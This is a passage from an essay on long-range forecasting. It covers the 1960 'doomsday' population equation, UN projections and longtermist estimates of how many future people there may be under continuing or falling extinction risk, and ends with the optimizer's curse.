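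Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to this is to choose policies that would be worthwhile whether the risk is high or negligible. This works for cheap measures with other benefits, such as better computer security. It is less helpful for expensive measures whose main benefit is preventing extinction, because their value depends on how likely extinction is.

Suppose a costly measure would reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction by a tenth. With 8 billion people alive, it would save an expected 24 million lives at the experts' estimate of 3%, and 3 million at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. Many governments would think the measure worthwhile in either case, so they may not need to settle the disagreement that remained after the tournament. But at the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million, the measure would save an expected 27 lives.

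## Projecting population by extending growth

That last calculation covers only the 8 billion people alive today. Including future generations requires a population projection, and the simplest way to make one is to extend past growth.

In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) extended the growth seen in about two thousand years of population data. They projected that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) put the population at around 8.3 billion.

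### The doomsday equation

A population that grows by a fixed percentage each year grows exponentially. Biologists often assume that the percentage falls as numbers rise, because individuals compete for food and space, so the population eventually levels off. Fruit flies in a milk bottle behave roughly like this. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people might be different. People communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at overcoming hazards and might grow faster. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population N:

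dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t is the year and t₀ is the date on which N becomes infinite. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and found the constants that fitted best:

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.990

Because k is close to 1, doubling the population roughly doubles its growth rate, and each doubling takes about half the time left before doomsday. The curve typically differed from the 24 estimates by about 7%, and the team put the date's margin of error at 5.5 years.

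| Year | Equation (start of year) | Actual population (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

For more than thirty years, the world had more people than the equation predicted. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby's page *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms, 2010) found that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the original 1960 article and the predicted doomsday. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes an essay in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall. According to Birchenall, the equation was also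 more accurate than conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Someone judging the equation by its record would therefore have trusted it most just before it failed.

### A projection or a forecast

Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster wanted to draw attention to the trouble that ever-faster growth would cause, and didn't believe the population would actually become infinite. The article's practical proposal was a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat-like control that would hold the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate. The date of 13 November was probably part of the joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

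Readers couldn't easily tell how serious he was. The historian Alan MacEachern notes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never admitted in print to joking. Von Foerster once wrote a withering reply to a critical letter, then had to revise it hurriedly when the editors told him that the letter was a joke too.

Other letters to *Science* were serious. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and the authors defended their mathematics and their conclusions. They titled a 1962 reply "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Demographers usually use "projection" for a calculation of what would happen under certain assumptions, and "forecast" for a claim about what will happen.

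The original article was formally a projection, because its subtitle made the result conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. But it also made forecasts, claiming that doomsday could be predicted to within about ten years and expressing confidence that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations. Textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography later cited the equation, usually at face value, which turned a conditional result into a much stronger claim.

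### Why a good fit wasn't enough

The 24 estimates were totals, which don't show why a population is growing. The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that better nutrition and medicine had caused the growth by keeping more children alive. Death rates can only fall so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer of them. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". International Business Times UK's *End of the World Prediction* gives the peak growth rate as about 2.3% a year, in 1963.

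No one could have predicted this change from the population totals alone. But people in 1960 could have used birth rates to show that the equation had to fail. The world's population can't grow faster than its birth rate, even if nobody dies. The highest national birth rates on record are around 50 births a year per 1,000 people, which limits growth to about 5% a year. The equation implies a yearly growth rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which passes 5% in 2007 and reaches 14% in 2020. Like the strength of rock at Yucca Mountain, this limit doesn't depend on how well a curve fits the data.

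The equation's failure also showed up earlier in growth rates than in totals. By 1993, the equation required growth of 2.9% a year, faster than the world's population had ever grown, and the actual rate was well below its 1963 peak. The totals still looked right only because the population had risen above the curve in earlier decades.

The 5.5-year margin of error covered uncertainty about the constants but not about whether growth would keep accelerating. Even the constants were less certain than the margin implies. Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a curve with doomsday in about 2100 and k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well. If both curves start from the same population in 1958, they stay within 40% of each other back to the year 0. The second curve fits noticeably worse, but estimates of ancient populations are uncertain by about as much as the curves differ.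 For 2020, the second curve gives 5.3 billion people, while the first gives 27 billion.

Von Foerster and colleagues thought they were extrapolating only about 4% beyond their last observation, because they were measuring in years since the time of Christ. Measured in people, the curve goes from 2.7 billion in 1958 to 205 billion at the start of 2026, and then to infinity. They added that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This shows that earlier data would have given similar dates, but not that any of the dates was right.

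They also ran the equation backwards, for fun, and it gave a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They explained that the equation assumes people communicate with each other, an assumption that loses its meaning in the distant past. They accepted that the equation works only under certain conditions, but they didn't ask whether those conditions would last another 66 years.

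Birchenall thinks they were wrong to treat the population trends of their own time as permanent. He imagines an observer in 200 BCE who extends the growth that followed the invention of farming and expects the population to reach today's level by the year 1000.

### Half a per cent for a thousand years

A constant growth rate never produces an infinite population, but over long periods small differences in the rate have enormous effects. If a population starts at N₀ and grows at a yearly rate r, after t years it is

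N = N₀ × (1 + r)^t

| Yearly growth | Change over 1,000 years | Result, starting from 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5% | multiplied by 147 | 1.2 trillion |
| +0.1% | multiplied by 2.7 | 22 billion |
| −0.1% | divided by 2.7 | 3 billion |
| −0.5% | divided by 150 | 55 million |

The growth rates in the first and last rows differ by one percentage point, and the results differ by a factor of 22,000. An error of one point is not unusually large. The world's growth rate has fallen by more than that since 1963, from about 2.3% to less than 1%.

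If an analyst's growth rate is wrong by δ, the projected population after t years is wrong by a factor of about e^(δt), so a longer projection needs a proportionally more accurate rate. An error of 0.1 percentage points over 10,000 years changes the projection by the same factor as an error of one percentage point over 1,000 years. Nobody can predict the average growth rate of the next 10,000 years to within 0.1 percentage points.

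### The United Nations projections

United Nations demographers project each country's population by age and sex rather than fitting a curve to the total. They apply estimated rates of birth, death and migration to each group, one year at a time. This works well for a few decades because most of the people who will be alive then have already been born. Further ahead, the result depends increasingly on guesses about how many children people will have.

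In the latest full set of United Nations projections, summarised in *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024), the world population rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to about 10.2 billion by 2100. The United Nations (2024) says the 2100 figure is 700 million lower than it expected a decade earlier. The previous edition, from 2022, gave a 95% range for 2100 of 8.9 to 12.4 billion. The top of that range is only 1.4 times the bottom, which is very narrow by the standards of existential risk research.

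Some earlier UN projections were very accurate. The UN's 1958 projection of about 6.3 billion people for 2000 was only about 2% too high, while the doomsday equation was about 11% too high. But the underestimates that Birchenall describes show that conventional methods could also be wrong for years at a time, and a projection can be right for one date partly because its errors cancel. None of these projections has yet been tested over a century or more.

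The UN now gives an 80% chance that the world's population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade ago. As with the asteroid forecasts, such a rise can be sound, but if the probabilities are accurate, at most three in eight forecasts of 30% will ever rise to 80%.

Some people think the peak will come much sooner. Resilience's *Peak Population Projections* (2024) describes two simple curve fits to recent trends, which put the peak at 2042 and 2033. Their author calls them "embarrassingly crude" and claims only that such an early peak shouldn't be ruled out. The fits share the weakness of the doomsday equation, although they predict an early peak instead of runaway growth.

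### If birth rates stay low

Population after the peak depends on whether birth rates recover. Literary Hub's *After the Spike*, an excerpt from a book by Spears and the economist Michael Geruso, reports that two-thirds of people already live in countries where birth rates are too low to sustain the population. The book's main projection assumes 1.6 children for every two adults, the current US average. Each generation is then about four-fifths the size of the one before. If a generation lasts 30 years, a population of 10 billion falls below 2 billion in a little over 200 years.

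*Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) uses the age-group method to follow such scenarios far beyond 2100. If fertility never rises back towards replacement, the level at which each generation replaces itself, the world will have had more than 2 billion people for only about 400 years. In that case, four-fifths of all human births, past and future, have already happened. About 120 billion people have been born so far, so roughly 30 billion would be still to come. Newberry's estimate of 10^30 future lives is more than 19 orders of magnitude larger.

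If fertility recovered to replacement level, the population would stop shrinking but would not return to its earlier size. Spears and colleagues found that the size at which it settles depends on when fertility starts to rise. At 1.6 children per couple, delaying that rise by a century roughly halves the final population, which stays at the lower level unless fertility later rises above replacement.

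Population Connection's *Population collapse?* objects that a newspaper graph of this work seemed to show humanity dying out soon after the peak, when the projected decline extends over 2,000 years. This is a fair complaint about the graph, but it doesn't affect the calculation. The calculation does assume constant low fertility, which becomes harder to defend over such a long period.

Some evidence supports the assumption. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) look at how many children women born in the same years have over their lifetimes. Where this number has fallen low, it has not rebounded. They conclude that persistent low fertility is "a likely future", though they accept that birth rates remain uncertain. But the record covers only a few generations, and the countries in it have been through many of the same changes in education, work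 and contraception, so they are not independent trials.

Compounding could also reverse the decline. Suppose 1% of the world belongs to communities that grow by 1% a year, while everyone else declines by 0.7% a year. The communities would make up half of the world's population after about 270 years, and the total would be rising again. This would happen only if their children kept having large families and stayed in the community, which is another assumption that nobody can check centuries in advance.

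*With a Whimper* (Spears and Geruso, 2023) warns that if the population falls far enough, humanity could become highly vulnerable to a threat that a larger population would survive. If extinction risk depends on population size in this way, an analyst can't choose the population and the hazard rate separately. Multiplying a shrinking population by survival chances that suit 8 billion people would overestimate the total.

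### Limits on growth

Growth has limits even if birth rates recover. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, considered the limits of economic growth in his 2021 essay *This Can't Go On*. After 8,200 years of 2% annual growth, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support more than one economy as large as today's. He concluded that growth at this rate can't last nearly that long.

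The argument is harder to dispute for population than for an economy. An economy could arguably become more valuable without using more material, but people need matter and space. If a population of 8.3 billion grew by 0.5% a year, there would be one person for every square metre of land in about 2,000 years, and people would together weigh more than the Earth after about 6,000 years.

A physical limit can rule out a projection, but it doesn't show where the population will settle. Willms replaced the doomsday equation with curves that level off and used them to predict how many people the planet can support. The curves have five adjustable constants, so they can fit past data closely, but the level at which they flatten is still an extrapolation.

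Settling other planets would raise the limit, but population still could not grow at a constant rate forever. Even if people spread in every direction at the speed of light, after 600 years the volume they could reach would be growing by only 0.5% a year, and that rate would keep falling. Estimates that include space settlement therefore usually start from the available stars and energy instead of a growth rate.

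## Adding up all possible future people

Philosophers estimate the number of future people by considering several possible futures, from a humanity that never leaves the Earth to one that fills the galaxy, and calculating an expected population across all of them. Their published estimates range from 10^14 to 10^30, mainly because philosophers treat the largest futures differently.

### Duration, capacity and probability

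For each possible future, an analyst estimates how long it lasts (T, in centuries) and its carrying capacity (C, the largest population it can support, in lives per century). Multiplying the two gives the number of lives in that future. The analyst then multiplies by the future's probability (p) and adds up the results:

expected population = p₁T₁C₁ + p₂T₂C₂ + p₃T₃C₃ + …

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, give a simple example. They suppose there is a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, and that 10 billion people live in each of those 10 million centuries:

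0.001 × 10^7 × 10^10 = 10^14

This is 100 trillion people, about a thousand times as many as have ever lived. Greaves and colleagues consider the figure conservative because it leaves out space settlement, and because they think it "seems hubristic" to be more than 99.9% sure that humanity won't last that long.

The total depends much more on the 0.1% probability than on how long the Earth will remain habitable. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney puts the remaining habitable time at about 500 million years on very cautious assumptions. Using that figure would halve the total, while lowering the probability to one in a million would divide it by a thousand.

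### The published estimates

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the number of stars in our galactic supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to estimate that it could contain 10^23 biological humans (quoted in Sittler, 2018, *The expected value of the long-term future*). With about 10^13 stars, that is 10 billion people around each one. The estimate is for people alive at one time, so the total over millions of years would be much larger.

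Ten years later, Bostrom gave a smaller figure that he called conservative. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he estimated that the reachable universe could support at least 10^35 biological lives, or 10^58 if people can exist as computer programs. The forum post *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment* reproduces his assumptions for biological lives, which are that a tenth of stars have a habitable planet and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. That averages 10^15 lives per star, so 10^35 lives require about 10^20 stars.

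Newberry points out that Bostrom was estimating how many people could exist, not the expected number. To estimate the expected number, Newberry set out a series of scenarios. In the smallest, humanity survives on Earth for a million years, with about 10 billion people per century. The million-year figure is based on the natural extinction risk and how long similar species have survived.

For the Solar System, he multiplied the Earth's population by two billion, because the Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. He assumed this civilisation would last between a million and 5 billion years, with every duration in that range equally likely. For the Milky Way, he used the 10 trillion years during which new stars will form, then allowed for the chance that vacuum decay ends everything sooner. Each larger scenario also has a digital version, in which 1% of the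 available energy runs minds that each use about 20 watts, as much as a human brain.

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) took six of these scenarios but didn't give each one a probability. They argued that any reasonable estimate of the expected population is at least 10^24, and checked whether their conclusions would hold at two lower values.

| Source | Lives | What the figure counts | Assumption that drives it |
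|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | 10^23 | People who could be alive at once | People settle a whole supercluster |
| Bostrom, 2013 | 10^16 | People who could ever live | A billion years on Earth |
| Bostrom, 2014 | 10^35 | People who could ever live | People settle the reachable universe |
| Bostrom, 2014 | 10^58 | People who could ever live | Digital minds fill the reachable universe |
| Greaves and colleagues | 10^14 | Expected population | A 0.1% chance of a billion years on Earth |
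| Newberry, Earth only | 10^14 | Expected population | A million years on Earth |
| Newberry, all scenarios | 10^30 | Expected population | Space settlement and digital minds |
| Newberry, pessimistic | 10^28 | Expected population | A 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System |
| Greaves and MacAskill, main | 10^24 | Expected population | Some chance of space settlement or digital minds |
| Greaves and MacAskill, low | 10^18 | Expected population | A one in a billion chance of settling the Solar System |
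| Greaves and MacAskill, restricted | 10^14 | Expected population | A million years on Earth |

### One future supplies nearly the whole total

The next table combines four of Newberry's scenarios with the credences (degrees of belief) of an imaginary reader who doubts that people will ever settle space.

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Lives | Reader's credence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
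| Earth | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 | About 99% | 10^14 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 | 1 in 100 | 10^25 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 | 1 in 10,000 | 10^32 |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 | 1 in a billion | 10^36 |

Her expected population is about 10^36, and 99.99% of it comes from the scenario she thinks has a one in a billion chance. If she became certain that people would settle the Solar System, the total would hardly change. If she lowered her credence in the last scenario to one in a trillion, the total would fall almost a thousandfold.

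The largest scenario dominates the expected population unless its probability shrinks at least as fast as its population grows. If a future would contain 10^34 lives, a 1 in 10,000 chance of it adds 10^30 to the expected population, and a 1 in 10 billion chance adds 10^24. Most people would describe both chances as "almost certainly not", and even superforecasters have shown only that they can use about 11 levels of probability between 0 and 100%. Nobody has shown they can judge probabilities this small, so an expected population calculated from them is equally unreliable.

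Scenarios with few future people do little to lower the expected total. Greaves and MacAskill note that a 50% chance of no future people only halves the expected number. They acknowledge that the largest scenario with any nonzero credence tends to determine the estimate. They included their two lower values because some readers would object to an argument that rests on tiny credences in speculative futures.

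Some defenders of longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, treat this dominance as a strength. A forum post titled *Strong longtermism is simply correct* argues that even a credence of 1 in 10^16 in a future of 10^56 people gives an expected population of 10^40, so disputes about the size of the future are unlikely to defeat the view. But the same calculation with a credence of 1 in 10^36 gives 10^20, and the argument would need a reason for preferring one credence to the other.

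To judge such credences, Greaves and MacAskill ask readers to imagine discovering that civilisation has spread from the Earth across many solar systems, and to compare their surprise with what they would feel on winning a lottery. Anyone who would find the lottery win more surprising should give space settlement a probability above roughly one in 10 million. This is a fair argument against being nearly certain that people will never leave the Solar System. It gives less support to the Milky Way scenarios, which also require people to fill the galaxy to capacity and survive for trillions of years. The public's answers about extinction also shifted hugely when researchers changed the question, which is a reason to distrust anyone's sense of surprise at probabilities this small.

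The choice of estimate for the total number of future people can reverse a practical conclusion. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $100 on finding the remaining asteroids more than 10 kilometres across would add 300,000 future lives on their main population estimate, 0.3 on their low one and 0.00003 on their restricted one. Spending the same $100 on mosquito nets saves about 0.025 lives now. With the same assumptions about asteroids, the survey is therefore 12 million times better than the nets on the main estimate and about 800 times worse on the restricted one.

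### Testing Newberry's figures

Newberry calls his Earth-bound estimate of 10^14 robust and describes 10^30 as more speculative. But he argues that the expected population remains almost unimaginably large even on very pessimistic assumptions. He imagines an extremely conservative reader who gives settlement of the Solar System a 1 in 10,000 chance and settlement of the galaxy no chance. This reader expects a trillionth of humanity's resources to support digital minds, which are a billion times as efficient as biological people. Newberry puts this reader's expected population at 10^28.

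A 1 in 10,000 chance of 10^27 lives contributes 10^23 expected lives, and the digital minds add only a thousandth of that. The published figure of 10^28 is about 100,000 times larger than this total, so either the calculation includes something missing from the list of inputs, or it contains a mistake.

The Milky Way scenario has a discrepancy of the same size. Newberry says he multiplied the Solar System's capacity of about 10^19 lives per century by the number of stars in the galaxy, at least 10^11. That gives 10^30, but he reports 10^25. Greaves and MacAskill repeated the lower number in their table, and so did one of their critics. None of their main arguments depends on it, and correcting it would raise the population estimate. Still, the error is harder to notice than a five-order-of-magnitude error in a country's population would be, because readers have no familiar figure to compare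 it with.

The headline figure of 10^30 is harder to explain. In Newberry's largest scenario, digital minds spread through every galaxy humanity could ever reach, and 10^54 people live. This scenario would contribute no more than 10^30 expected people only if its probability were at most 10^-24. Yet he argues that it would be "unduly sceptical" to think intergalactic travel close to impossible, and he thinks digital people deserve a non-negligible credence. Someone who agreed with him on both points and gave the combined scenario a one in a million chance would get 10^48 expected people.

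He doesn't state the credences that led to 10^30, so readers can't tell where the difference comes from. His use of a Monte Carlo simulation may partly explain it. A simulation that draws a few thousand possible futures will probably never draw one with a one in a million chance, and its average will then leave out the largest term. The 10^30 estimate is not robust, because readers who accept his arguments about credence should get a far larger number and those who share his pessimistic reader's views should get 10^23.

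The Earth-bound figure is more credible, but it also depends on a small probability. Newberry based it on natural risks alone, then asked whether human-made risks should lower it. He thought not, because they could take away at most the million years he had assumed, while people who learned to control all the risks might survive for hundreds of millions of years. His argument works if the chance of surviving for a billion years is at least about 1 in 1,000, which contributes a million years on average. A chance of one in a million contributes only a thousand years, or about 10^11 lives.

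He concludes that anyone who expects fewer than 100 trillion future lives must be extraordinarily confident that humanity will soon destroy itself. But a moderate risk of extinction that never goes away would also keep the expected number below 100 trillion.

### A risk that continues

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that most large estimates ignore the risk that something goes wrong. Multiplying how long humanity could last by the number of people who could live in each period gives the number who would live if nothing went wrong.

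The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six. If extinction had that probability in every century, it would come in the sixth century on average, so humanity could expect to complete five more. At 10^10 births a century, that is

5 × 10^10 = 50 billion future lives

Counting everyone born in the century of the catastrophe raises this to 60 billion. Both figures are under 10^11 and smaller than the number of people who have already lived. One in six may be too high for an extinction rate, because some existential catastrophes would leave survivors. But even at 1% per century, the expected number is about 10^12, one hundredth of the estimate that Newberry calls robust.

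Thorstad made the same calculation for the larger scenarios.

| Scenario | Without continuing risk | 20% risk per century | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth for a million years | 10^14 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 4 × 10^19 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^28 |

These figures favor the other side, because he spread each population evenly over time, as if the Solar System were full from the first century. People would first have to survive long enough to fill it. At a risk of one in six per century, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 83 million. If people had filled the Solar System by then, and the risk stayed the same, they could expect to survive five more centuries, with 10^19 lives in each. Multiplying by the chance of getting that far gives 6 × 10^11 expected lives. If filling the Solar System took 20,000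 years, the result would be about 7,000.

Thorstad also objects to how Bostrom described the benefits of reducing risk. Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, would be worth 100 million lives if 10^16 are at stake. This reduction is larger than it sounds because it applies to the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of surviving that long, the average risk per century must be less than two in a million, which is roughly 100,000 times below one in six. People alive today might reduce the risk in their own century, but they have little control over the next 10 million centuries.

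Continuing extinction risk also raises the estimated cost of saving a year of life. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its value. Using their power-law estimates, and assuming that humanity otherwise survives for a million years, they found that it would cost $18–50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad added a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to $7,100–20,000. When he also assumed that the programme would reduce risk only in the current century, it rose to $35,000–100,000. With a total risk of 1% per century instead of 20%, this last range falls to $1,800–5,000, which is still well above the cost of about $100 per year of life saved by charities that prevent malaria.

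If the risk of extinction stays high, there are few future people to save, and averting one catastrophe mostly exposes humanity to the next. People who argue that the danger is high to show that preventing extinction is important, as many do, can therefore weaken their own case.

### Capacity is not population

Thorstad also objects that carrying capacity is the number of people a place could support, not the number who will live there. According to Newberry, almost all published estimates of the Earth's capacity are above 4 billion, and some are in the hundreds of billions. Yet if birth rates stay below replacement, only about 30 billion more people will be born, even without a catastrophe.

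Tarsney modelled a civilisation that spreads in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. In this model, money does more good preventing extinction than improving health today, as long as extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad used a slower speed based on how people usually migrate. Settlers have little reason to leave a new planet until it becomes crowded, so he allowed a thousand years before each colony sends out another, five light-years away. This expansion is 20 times slower, so the settled volume at any given date is 8,000 times smaller. Preventing extinction is then the better use of money only if the risk is below about 0.15% per century.

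This criticism lowers the totals less reliably than the one about continuing risk. The thousand-year delay is as much a guess as the speed it replaced. As Thorstad acknowledges, it also may not apply to digital minds, since minds programmed to value expansion might fill the available space more readily than people would. Given even a small probability, such a population would dominate the total again.

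### If the danger passes

The strength of the continuing-risk argument depends on whether the hazard rate stays constant. Ord doesn't think it will. Newberry reports that Ord gives an existential catastrophe about a 17% chance over the next century and about a 50% chance over the whole future. These figures imply a risk of about 40% for all later centuries combined, if humanity survives the next one. At a constant one in six per century, humanity would face that much risk in less than three centuries.

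His view is a version of what philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives the present period. If the risk is one in six per century for the next ten centuries and then drops, the chance of surviving the dangerous period is about 16%. The table gives the expected population for several levels of risk after the drop, assuming 10^10 births a century.

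| Risk per century after the first ten | Expected future lives |
|---|---|
| Still one in six | 5 × 10^10 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 × 10^11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7 × 10^12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^13 |
| 1 in a million | 1.6 × 10^15 |

Reaching 10^14 would require the later risk to fall to about 1 in 60,000 per century, 10,000 times lower than in the dangerous period. The risk would also have to fall soon, because if the dangerous period lasted 5,000 years instead of 1,000, the chance of surviving it would be about 1 in 9,000.

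But the time of perils hypothesis raises the expected population even for someone who thinks it unlikely. If it has a 1% chance of being right, and the later risk would be one in a million, it contributes 1.6 × 10^13 lives, about 300 times as many as the constant-risk case. The expected population stays below 10^11 only if this version of the hypothesis has less than about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being right. The dominance of one scenario therefore also weakens Thorstad's low totals, which apply only if the constant rate is almost certain.

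Sittler considers what would make the risk fall. One possibility is that a few causes, such as pandemics and war between great powers, account for most of it. If humanity survived another 100,000 years, that would be good evidence that people had brought those causes under control. It is therefore natural to expect the risk to fall if humanity survives that long, even for someone who thinks it probably won't.

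Alternatively, new technologies may keep creating new dangers. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If the urn never runs out, surviving every previous draw doesn't make the next one safe. The risk might even rise if the technologies that take longest to discover are also the most dangerous.

Some philosophers expect humanity to reach technological maturity, the point at which it has discovered every important technology and survived them all. Sittler considers a case in which 500 technologies on the way each carry an independent 1% risk of extinction, so the chance of surviving them all is about 0.7%. Even on this pessimistic assumption, the expected population would be about 7 × 10^14 if a billion safe years on Earth followed. With 5,000 such technologies, the chance of survival would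 be about 10^-22, and the expected population would no longer be large. The estimate therefore depends on how many dangerous technologies remain to be discovered, which nobody knows.

Space settlement could also lower the risk, because a disaster on one planet might leave the others unharmed. But extra settlements offer little protection against a disaster that could affect all of them, such as a war between them or vacuum decay. If independent settlements do make humanity safer, the largest populations will also be the safest, and an analyst who estimates population and risk separately will underestimate the total number of future people.

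The philosopher Nick Beckstead has argued that it would be overconfident to give humanity less than a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years. Sittler replies that surviving that long means getting through 10 million separate centuries. Even if the risk of extinction in each century were only one in a million, the chance of surviving them all would be about 1 in 22,000. Both descriptions are correct, and whether 1% seems too low or far too high can depend on which one a person hears. Which reaction is more reasonable depends on whether the same few dangers persist across the centuries or new ones keep appearing.

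The hypothesis also requires later generations to keep risk very low. A single century with a one in ten risk adds about as much danger as 100,000 centuries at one in a million. Thorstad points out that each generation would have to make sacrifices to keep risk low while most of the benefits went to people not yet born, and that earlier generations could not enforce an agreement. Supporters therefore need a reason to expect safety to last without continual sacrifice, such as technology or institutions that would be very hard to undo.

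### Which inputs evidence can narrow

Astronomers can reduce the uncertainty about physical limits. The two figures for how long the Earth will remain habitable differ by only a factor of two, and astronomers can use telescopes to learn how many planets resemble the Earth. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of more than 250 million rocky planets in the habitable zones of stars in the Milky Way. This is about one for every 400 stars, using Newberry's lowest count of stars, so the number of people the galaxy could support depends on whether they would need such planets or could live in habitats they built. Engineers could learn more by building sealed habitats and measuring how much energy and material each inhabitant needs.

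Demographic data can narrow estimates of the next century's population, and perhaps show whether birth rates recover after a long period below replacement, but they are little help in predicting a society thousands of years from now. A self-supporting settlement on Mars would make the lowest credences in space settlement unreasonable, but it wouldn't show whether settlers would go on to fill the Solar System.

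For digital minds, hardware measurements could help establish how much energy a program needs to match a human brain, but they would not show whether the program was conscious. Greaves and MacAskill argue that leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow for conscious programs, but philosophers and scientists have not agreed on a test for consciousness. Newberry bases his case partly on surveys of when AI experts expect machines to do most human jobs, and he accepts that a machine could do those jobs without being a person.

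No evidence now available can determine the hazard rate of the distant future as precisely as these estimates require. By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 centuries without a catastrophe to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 per century. Research on today's weapons and diseases can improve estimates for the next few decades, but it can't reveal the dangers of technologies that don't exist yet.

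The same is true of the probability that people or digital minds will fill the galaxy for trillions of years. Someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000 and someone who puts it at 1 in 10 billion expect to see almost exactly the same things in their lifetimes, yet their estimates of the expected future population differ by a factor of a million.

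## Whether credibility should fall as the claimed number grows

People who compare estimates usually choose the option with the most striking one, such as the charity that seems to save the most lives or the design that seems least likely to fail. That estimate is the most likely to contain a large error in the option's favour. A very large figure can therefore deserve less trust than a moderate one produced by the same method.

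### Choosing the best of many estimates

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even when every estimate is right on average. In one example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each with an independent error whose standard deviation is one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

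The disappointment is much greater when estimates can be wrong by orders of magnitude. Suppose 100 projects are equally good, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The highest estimate will typically be 2.5 orders of magnitude too high, or about 300 times the project's true value. The table gives the typical exaggeration for other cases.

| Number of equally good options | Error of one order of magnitude | Error of two orders | Error of three orders |
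|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 times | 50 times | 350 times |
| 10 | 35 times | 1,200 times | 41,000 times |
| 100 | 320 times | 100,000 times | 33 million times |
| 1,000 | 1,700 times | 3 million times | 5 billion times |

Small numbers have the same problem in reverse. If an engineer compares 100 designs that each have a one in a million chance of failing, and picks the one with the lowest estimate, that estimate will typically be about three in a billion. The same bias can arise without anyone choosing deliberately, such as when 100 people estimate the same quantity and journalists quote the most dramatic answer.

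The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If the true values of the 100 projects also vary by one order of magnitude, the best-looking project will typically appear about 3,500 times as good as a middling one and actually be about 60 times as good. Choosing it is still sensible, even though its estimate is about 60 times too high. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their published figures because of an error in their simulation, but the expected disappointment still shrank as the true values moved further apart.

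Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, discusses a similar paper published a year after theirs and notes that both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method uses the whole set of estimates to work out how much the options' true values vary. If the estimates vary by 1.4 orders of magnitude and the errors account for 1, the true values must vary by about 1, because 1.4² ≈ 1² + 1². Each estimate should then move halfway back towards the average on a logarithmic scale. If the estimates vary only as much as the errors do, there is no evidence that any option is better than the others.

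The method requires many comparable estimates and a good idea of their errors. Analysts may have these for medical treatments but not for the long-term future of humanity, where they must get the prior from somewhere else.

### Combining an estimate with a prior

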